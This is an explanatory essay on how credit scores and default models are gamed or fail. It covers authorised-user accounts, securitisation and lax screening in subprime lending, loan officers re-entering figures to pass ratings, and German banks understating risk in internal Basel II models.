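The finding is compatible with that of Avery and colleagues, whose model predicted slightly better with these accounts than without them, if the accounts carry some information but receive too much weight. On the invented scale, where every 50 points halve the odds of default, about 2 per cent of people at 700 default and about 3 per cent of those at 670. A parent's card lifts a young borrower from 670 to 700. If the card carries no information, about 3 per cent of such borrowers will default, and if they deserve all 30 points, about 2 per cent will. A rate of 2.6 per cent would mean that they deserve about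 ten of the 30 points, so the scoring company should cut the weight by two-thirds rather than drop the accounts. The answer could be quite different with real default rates, but the same comparison would give it. In Avery and colleagues' older data, the accounts made practically no difference to predictions for people under 30.

In *Born to be Subprime*, Bach, Campa and colleagues studied young people who inherit a parent's credit history and also found that it raised their first scores. Those scores were very persistent and had lasting effects on who got a mortgage or a credit card. The inherited history affected later outcomes only through the initial score. This is less reassuring than finding that unearned points disappear after a few years. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since a borrower can lose points and still keep a house, but they differ on how quickly experience corrects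 the score.

Few of these families are buying access to an account. Kiplinger's *Kids and Money* describes parent and child as the most common pairing. Parents may want a student to have a card for emergencies, or to learn how to use one while someone else watches the bill. If the child learns something, part of the higher score reflects real improvement. But the entry in the credit file is the same whether the parents wanted to cover groceries, teach budgeting or help the child get a mortgage later. A score can therefore overrate people who never meant to game it, and closing every company that sells access to accounts would not correct this.

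### Have credit scores inflated?

Scores have also risen across the American population. The publication Money puts the national average at 715, up from the high 680s in 2009, just after the financial crisis. In 2019, economists at Moody's Analytics argued that years of economic growth had inflated credit scores, so a lender using an old cut-off might be taking on more risk than it realised. FICO says its score is meant to rank borrowers, and that the default rate at any given score changes with the economy and lenders' policies. FICO and VantageScore both make money from their scores, so neither is a disinterested judge, but a score can still rank borrowers correctly when the default rate at each score changes.

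On the same invented scale, suppose a recession doubles everyone's odds of default. The default rate rises from about 2 to 4 per cent at a score of 700, and from about 7 to 14 per cent at 600. Borrowers at 700 are still safer than those at 600, but a lender that accepts everyone above 650 and based its interest rates on last year's losses will lose money. FICO and Moody's could therefore both be right, FICO about the ranking and Moody's about the danger to that lender.

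Authorised-user accounts are a different problem because only some people have them. They put a borrower who was given 30 points ahead of one who earned 20, which damages the ranking too, so FICO's general defence does not cover them.

Economic growth can raise credit scores without anybody gaming them. People who keep their jobs miss fewer payments, and they really are safer borrowers for as long as the jobs last. Credit bureaus also delete most late payments after seven years, so towards the end of a long expansion few files show how borrowers coped with the last recession. Somebody with six months' savings and somebody with none may then both have perfect records, and the score cannot separate them.

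The pandemic changed both what people paid and what lenders reported. A March 2020 law required lenders that let a customer postpone payments to keep reporting the account as up to date if it had been up to date before. The government also paused payments on federal student loans until the autumn of 2023, and new missed payments on them did not return to credit files until 2025. A borrower could keep a clean record through months when they would otherwise have fallen behind. The relief also left borrowers with more cash for other bills, so some of the improvement in their records was genuine, at least while the relief lasted.

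Scores can also rise simply because the credit bureaus change their rules. In 2017 and 2018 the bureaus removed court judgments over debts, as well as tax liens, which are government claims on the property of people who owe tax. In 2022 and 2023 they removed paid medical debts and medical debts under $500. Anyone with such an entry could gain points overnight with no change in risk. Whether this made the scores worse at ranking borrowers by risk depends on how much the deleted entries had helped to predict default.

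Debt relief can raise borrowers' scores by reducing what they owe, which ought to make their other bills easier to pay. *Student Debt Cancellation Raised Credit Scores 17 Points And Homeownership, Study Finds* (Farrington, 2026) describes a study of credit records in which cancelling federal student debt raised scores by 17 points and homeownership by 1.2 percentage points. The score gain might still overstate or understate the fall in these borrowers' risk, which could be checked by tracking their later defaults.

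Authorised-user accounts are too rare, and usually too ordinary, to explain much of the national rise. In Avery and colleagues' sample they added about two and a half FICO points to the scores of the 35 per cent who had them, or less than one point on average across everyone. A gain of 30 points for 16 per cent of today's 21-year-olds adds about five points to the average for that age, and perhaps half of that is new since 2010. This calculation leaves out other methods, such as paying off a card for a day. We cannot tell how common those methods are from a higher national average, or from a higher default rate at a given score, because growth, payment pauses and rule changes affect the same figures. Comparing people who have the same score on the same date, as the Rice and Wisconsin researchers did, removes most of these influences.

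Even that comparison assumes that the score only measures risk. In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) found that a low score can also cause default. They compared people on either side of a 14-day limit that affects whether a further credit application counts as a separate inquiry. An extra counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. This did not increase default among people with clean records, but it raised default over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points among those whose files already contained serious problems. For that second group, they estimate that at least 13 per cent of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling.

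By the same reasoning, an undeserved rise in score might prevent some defaults by giving people cheaper loans. This remains a guess, because Duarte and Fonseca measured the effect of losing points. They found no response among people with clean records, which suggests that the effect would matter little for most young authorised users. Their result bears more directly on what scoring companies should aim for. A company has reason to limit the defaults its own score causes if it wants accurate forecasts, but not if it wants the widest possible separation between defaulters and everyone else, because each default that a low score causes makes the score look better.

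## Lenders and banks that work to the model

Lenders and their employees also gain when borrowers score well. A mortgage company gains if the loans it sells look safe to the buyer, and a loan officer on commission gains when an application passes. A bank can save money if its own risk model makes its borrowers look reliable to the regulator. In each case, the lender or employee usually knows the model better than any borrower does.

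### Why a lender stops asking questions

Securitisation turns loans into tradable investments. A lender sells its mortgages, a financial firm pools them, and investors buy claims on the borrowers' payments. If borrowers default, most of the loss then falls on investors who have never met them.

Investors know only hard information about a borrower, which a lender can document and pass on. The main examples are the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. Soft information is whatever a lender learns but cannot prove to an outsider. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives as examples how secure a borrower's job is and whether they have large expenses coming up.

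Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that lenders who sell their loans stop collecting soft information. An invented example shows the incentive they lose by selling. Suppose 100 people with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio each apply for a $100,000 mortgage. Eighty have a 5 per cent chance of defaulting and 20 have a 40 per cent chance, and a $300 interview reveals which are which. The lender makes $10,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $40,000 on a default, so on average it earns $7,500 on a safe borrower and loses $10,000 on a risky one. If it keeps its loans, it will spend $30,000 interviewing all the applicants to avoid losing $200,000 on the risky ones.

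Now suppose the lender sells every loan. Investors cannot check what it learned in the interviews, so they pay the same price for each of the 100 loans. If they believe it has turned risky applicants away, they pay $107,500 a loan, and the lender makes $7,500 even on a risky borrower. If they realize it accepts risky applicants, they pay only $104,000, the average value of all 100 loans. The lender still makes $4,000 on each loan, so it has no reason to hold interviews. Without them, the default rate at this score and loan-to-value ratio rises from 5 to 12 per cent.

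In this example, borrowers with the same score are now a worse risk because the lender now accepts some applicants with that score it would once have refused. Nobody has changed a feature or lied on a form.

A lender that sells only some of its loans still has a reason to be careful. If the lender in the example cannot choose which loans to keep, it will interview everyone when it expects to sell less than about 49 per cent of its loans, and nobody when it expects to sell more than about 61 per cent. Rajan and colleagues prove that their model has two thresholds of this kind.

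### Subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006

The study tested the theory on American subprime mortgages, which mostly went to people with recent credit problems. Lenders securitised about 30 per cent of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85 per cent in 2006. The data covered more than 90 per cent of securitised subprime loans, and the main results are for loans to buy a first home.

If lenders were ignoring soft information, interest rates should have depended increasingly on what investors could see. In the 2009 draft, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3 per cent of the variation in rates on loans made in 1997, and almost 50 per cent in 2006. Rates also converged among borrowers with the same score. The standard deviation of rates shrank by nearly 7 per cent a year at scores between 500 and 599, compared with 2.5 per cent at scores of 600 and above. The faster convergence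 at low scores fits the theory, because soft information matters more when the hard information is discouraging.

Rajan and colleagues then fitted a logit model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised about 35 per cent of subprime loans on average. The model predicted default within two years from the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and a few other features of the loan. When they applied it to loans from 2001 to 2006, it predicted too few defaults in every year, and the error grew. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 per cent defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. For loans made in 2006, the gap was 25.5 points.

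The predictions also became a poorer guide to which borrowers would default. A measure of how well they explained individual defaults fell from 7 per cent on the original loans to about 3 per cent on loans from 2001 and 1 per cent on loans from 2006. Some drop is normal when a model is applied to new data. But a general rise in defaults is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because this test rescales the predictions before comparing them with the defaults. The model probably became worse at ranking borrowers by risk, as well as at estimating how likely they were to default.

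The interest rate, one of the model's own inputs, may have contributed to this. While lenders still used soft information to set rates, a high rate could be a sign that the lender had noticed something worrying. The published article, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), reports that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased. It also describes the mechanism more broadly, saying that lenders ignored any relevant information they did not have to report to investors.

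### How much of the error came from lenders

House prices began to fall while many of the later loans were still new, which would have raised defaults however carefully lenders had chosen their borrowers. Rajan and colleagues therefore gave the model the change in house prices in each borrower's state over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known when the loan was made. They also refitted the model each year on all the earlier loans. The table shows how far each version underpredicted default, in percentage points.

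| Version of the model | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, to loans from 1997 to 2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted each year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted each year, with later house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Refitting removed a good part of the error, but each refit still relied mostly on loans from years with less securitisation. House prices accounted for 41 per cent of the remaining error for 2005 and 60 per cent for 2006.

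Lenders can't be blamed for all of the remainder. The model learned how house prices affect default mainly from years in which prices rose, so it may have underestimated the effect of a fall. Prices also fell much further in some neighbourhoods than the state averages show. Loans made between 2001 and 2004 are better evidence, because national house prices were higher two years after each loan than when it was made. The model underpredicted defaults on those loans too, and adding house prices made little difference.

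Another test compares borrowers who documented their income and assets with those who documented only their assets or nothing. Soft information should matter more for the second group, and from 2003 onwards the model's errors were much larger for them. The two kinds of loan were common in largely the same postal districts, so local slumps should have affected both, although borrowers with little paperwork may have been more vulnerable. For loans made in 2001 and 2002, the errors were about the same in both groups, so the comparison does not support the theory in those years.

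Rajan and colleagues also ran a placebo test on loans made before securitisation took off, when the effect should have been absent. They used loans with little documentation from the late 1990s to predict defaults on similar loans made in 1999 and 2000. The average error was close to zero.

Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. The first is that the cheaper funds lenders got from securitisation made riskier borrowers worth accepting. But a lender that knowingly accepted both safer and riskier people with the same score should have charged them different rates, and rates converged instead. The second is that borrowers inflated their own scores before applying. Their scores should then have dropped soon afterwards, especially among people with low scores and little paperwork, for whom the model failed worst. In a separate set of subprime loans, such drops were more common among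 high scorers and unrelated to paperwork.

The evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe soft information in a data set and the researchers did not know what share of its loans each lender sold. They also compared trends across the whole market during a decade in which much else changed.

### Models also failed after private securitisation collapsed

Private securitisation of mortgages collapsed around 2008. If securitisation had been the only reason default models failed, the models should have worked better afterwards. Kiefer and Mayock (2020) found that they could still be very inaccurate in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation working paper *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*.

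Kiefer and Mayock studied millions of mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, covering borrowers with good and bad credit and including loans that lenders had kept. They fitted models to loans from one period and predicted serious default within two years on loans from another. Logit models predicted poorly, and so did random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Kiefer and Mayock call the securitisation explanation "unsatisfying" because the failures were not confined to the housing boom.

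Kiefer and Mayock propose a different cause, which does not require any lender to have behaved differently. People usually default after something goes wrong, such as losing a job or seeing the value of their home fall. A lender's data describe borrowers before any of this happens, and the link between those data and later misfortunes changes over time. For example, buyers with small deposits may do well while prices rise and be the first in trouble when prices fall. Kiefer and Mayock support this explanation with a long-running survey of American households' finances.

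A model may therefore predict too few defaults simply because the economy had a bad year. This possibility weakens the most striking of Rajan and colleagues' numbers, the 25.5-point error for 2006, more than the rest of their case. Changing economic conditions do not obviously explain why interest rates came to depend so heavily on what investors could see, or why rates converged most among borrowers with low scores.

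The years after 2008 are also an imperfect test of what happens when lenders keep their loans, because lenders could still pass much of the risk to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two government-sponsored companies continued to buy mortgages and guarantee them to investors, though under stricter rules about which loans qualified.

Rajan and colleagues warn that adding more years of data can make predictions worse, because the data then mixes loans made under different incentives. Kiefer and Mayock, however, found that training on a mixture of good and bad economic years generally made logit models more stable, though it did little for random forests. A model can learn the effects of a recession from a longer history, but not how lenders will behave once they have a new reason to be careless.

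### The jump in defaults at a score of 620

A credit-score cut-off seemed to offer a cleaner test. Borrowers who score 619 and 620 are almost identical, so if lenders treat them differently, later defaults can show the effect of that treatment. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007), which shares two authors with the subprime study, used this idea. It argued that investors followed a rule of thumb and were much more willing to buy loans to people who scored at least 620.

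Keys and colleagues found that, among securitised loans with little documentation, borrowers with credit scores just above 620 defaulted more often than those just below, although a higher score should predict fewer defaults. They concluded that lenders had checked the higher-scoring applicants less carefully because the lenders expected to sell those loans.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, agree that lenders checked applicants with credit scores above 620 less carefully, but dispute the reason. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders to use credit-score cut-offs to decide how closely to examine an application. The cut-offs then spread through the software that lenders used to process loans. In their account, a lender examined an applicant with a score of 619 more closely because its instructions or software required it, whether or not it meant to sell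 the loan.

Careful checking below a cut-off can by itself make accepted borrowers just below it default less often than those just above it. Suppose the cut-off is 620, and 15 of every 100 applicants would default at a score of either 619 or 620. If the lender checks applicants at 619 closely and rejects five of the 15 who would default, 10 of the remaining 95 default, or about 10.5 per cent. At 620, without those checks, 15 per cent default. The score ranked the applicants well, but it is misleading about the accepted borrowers because the lender used it to decide whom to investigate.

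To tell the two explanations apart, Bubb and Kaufman used data that included loans the lenders had kept, which Keys and colleagues' main data set lacked. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at scores of 620 and 660. The share of loans that lenders sold did not jump at either score, as it should have if easier selling had caused the lax checks.

These jumps also help explain why credit scores in the general population showed no cluster at 620, while the scores of people who got mortgages rose in steps. Lenders accepted more people above each cut-off, and borrowers do not seem to have pushed their own scores over it.

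Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had combined two separate markets. They argued that only private investors used the 620 rule, so including loans meant for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hid the jump in sales to private investors. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped, since at least 18 per cent of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found a jump in defaults without a jump in sales among mortgages too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. Lenders kept using the cut-offs in 2008 and 2009, when hardly any private buyers remained.

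The two sides also disagree about Georgia and New Jersey laws against predatory lending. Keys and colleagues treated the laws as a natural experiment that made loans harder to sell without otherwise changing how lenders behaved. Bubb and Kaufman point out that the laws restricted risky lending directly, for instance by requiring lenders to believe that certain borrowers could afford the payments. They also found that the laws had no effect on the share of loans sold.

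Bubb and Kaufman make the stronger argument, mainly because they could see the loans that lenders kept. Their paper, *Securitization and moral hazard* (2014), concludes only that the cut-offs cannot show how securitisation affects lenders' care, which leaves open whether securitisation did harm. Rajan and colleagues cite the 620 result as extra support, but their findings on interest rates and defaults do not depend on it.

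### Re-entering the data until the loan passes

If lenders neglect soft information, or use it to favour their friends, a bank might prefer to decide on hard information alone, but somebody still has to enter that information. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a large European bank where a computer made the decision and loan officers could not overrule it.

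The officers entered an applicant's income, costs, assets and debts, and the system combined these with other records into a rating from 1 (best) to 24. It rejected applicants rated worse than a cut-off. An officer could then change the figures and ask for a new rating. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt, but the officers generally did not know that a little-used risk-management system had stored every attempt. That system contained 442,255 attempts for 242,011 applications made between May 2008 and June 2010.

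Loan officers could earn a bonus of up to a quarter of their salary. The bonus depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. Getting a loan approved was worth about 20 times as much to an officer as improving an approved customer's rating by one step. The bank checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans, so an officer who invented figures ran some risk of being caught.

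In one case, on the afternoon of 4 May 2009, a customer applied for a loan of €4,000 and the loan officer recorded existing debts of €23,000. The rating was 12, one step short of the cut-off. The officer raised the recorded monthly income by €50, but this was not enough. The officer then cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. Half a minute later, the officer changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed. The officer changed them back to €10,000 and issued the loan, 13 minutes after the first attempt.

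Repeated attempts can also be honest corrections, so Berg and colleagues looked at what happened when the bank tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. The table shows the average number of attempts per application, by rating on the first attempt.

| First rating | Cut-off at 14 | Cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
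| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 13 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |
| 16 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

The number of attempts jumped between 14 and 15 under the old rule and between 11 and 12 under the new one. If the officers were only correcting typing errors, the jump should not have moved with the cut-off. They behaved much as Hardt and colleagues' model predicts for applicants, putting in the most effort for people just short of acceptance. About 16 per cent of the applications that failed at first had passed by the last attempt.

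The extra attempts also predicted default. Berg and colleagues compared first-year defaults among loans with the same final rating. Before January 2009, 7.1 per cent of loans that only just passed defaulted if the officer had made one or two attempts, and 12.2 per cent if the officer had made more. Under the new cut-off, the figures were 7.8 and 10.1 per cent. Away from the cut-off, the number of attempts made no significant difference. The first rating predicted default and the change in rating did not, which suggests that the officers were not mainly correcting mistakes, since corrections should have made the ratings more accurate.

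Some details also look more like manipulation than correction. Defaults were higher when officers made their attempts in quick succession and when they had reduced a customer's recorded debts or costs. Reducing these is easier than adding income because an officer can leave something out.

The effect on the bank's whole loan book was smaller than these comparisons suggest, because most applications passed comfortably the first time. Across all loans, a typical increase in the number of attempts was associated with a rise of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in the default rate, which was about 2.5 per cent. But lending margins are thin, and the published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers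 who were behind on sales did more of it towards the end of the year.

The bank did not vary its bonuses, so the study cannot show what the same officers would have done on a fixed salary. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a company that experimented with moving loan officers from fixed salaries to pay based on loan volume. The officers made 31 per cent more loans, the average loan was 15 per cent larger, and the default rate rose by 28 per cent. These officers influenced lending decisions directly, so the result concerns lax approval as well as false data.

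A model fitted to the European bank's official records would be trained on the altered figures. In those records, customers with modest debts would default surprisingly often, so the model might underestimate how much debt matters. Saving every attempt would help the bank more than a more sophisticated model, since the first entry was the informative one. But once officers knew that every attempt was saved, they could work out on paper which figures would be approved before typing anything.

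### Banks that estimate their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Capital is expensive, so banks usually want to hold less of it. Basel I, the first international agreement on capital, set the same requirement for every ordinary company loan, safe or risky. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate a borrower's chance of default over the next year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed.

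The bank fits the model and also gains from a low prediction. The regulator has to approve the model but knows less about the borrowers than the bank does. A large bank may also have more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters between them.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines the new approach in Germany, using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, with risk estimates up to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the approach, but these were the largest and made about half the loans.

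The banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, because the regulator had to approve each model first. This made it possible to compare two banks lending to the same company when one had already moved its loan and the other was still waiting. Both banks had to estimate the company's chance of default over the next year, but only the first bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold.

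For the same company in the same year, banks under the new rules estimated a chance of default 22 to 29 per cent lower than banks under the old rules did. If a bank under the old rules put the chance at 0.38 per cent, the median in the data, one under the new rules would put it at about 0.28 per cent. The lower estimates reduced the capital requirement by roughly 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. The difference in estimates remained when Behn and colleagues allowed for anything that affected all of a bank's estimates in a given year.

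The lower estimates understated the risk of default. In an earlier version of their paper for the European Central Bank, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that the estimates used for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Estimates for loans still under the old rules did not understate it in the same way. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used actual default rates for the loans under the new rules, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76 per cent more than they had to hold. The figure is rough because actual default rates include some bad luck that no model could have foreseen.

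Interest rates suggest that the banks knew more about risk than their models' estimates reflected. Loans under the new rules carried interest rates similar to or higher than those on the same company's other loans, even though their estimated risk was lower. Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates from repayment records and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the data. In the subprime market, lenders stopped gathering some information about borrowers, so interest rates no longer reflected it. The German banks seem to have kept such information and used it to set interest rates, but left it out of the estimates that determined their capital requirements.

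The estimates were also furthest below actual default rates for the companies that looked safest, where underestimating risk saved the most capital. Required capital rises steeply with risk among very safe companies and more slowly among risky ones, so cutting a low estimate by a tenth of a percentage point saves more than cutting a high one by the same amount. In Gamba and Hennessy's model of loan pricing, by contrast, the riskiest borrowers have the most to gain. Banks short of capital reported lower estimates than other banks did for the same company.

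Banks underestimated default rates most in new lending. Their estimates fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Estimates for existing customers did not suddenly fall when a portfolio moved to the new rules, and Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. They describe the pattern as "akin to Goodhart's law". The banks had shown that their models worked on past loans, but the reform then gave them a reason to favour companies whose risk the model underestimated, or to leave unfavourable soft information out of the estimate.

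Banks with portfolios still awaiting approval had a particular reason to be accurate, because they were trying to convince the regulator that their models were reliable. The gap of 22 to 29 per cent may therefore partly reflect unusual care before approval. Such care would not explain why the estimates after approval were too low compared with actual defaults.

Similar evidence comes from the United States. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the risk estimates of banks that had lent jointly to the same borrower. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk.

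In Germany, banks that adopted the new approach increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that did not, especially to companies with low estimated risk. Regulators had wanted to steer banks towards safer borrowers, but the lowest risk estimates understated actual defaults the most, and the new loans were at least as risky as those under the old rules.

Basel III, the next agreement, kept the internal models but limited how much capital a bank could save by using them. Like the flatter scoring rules that Frankel and Kartik recommend, the limit reduces the reward for a low estimate of risk. But a bank that models its risk honestly and has unusually safe borrowers may have to hold more capital than their risk justifies.
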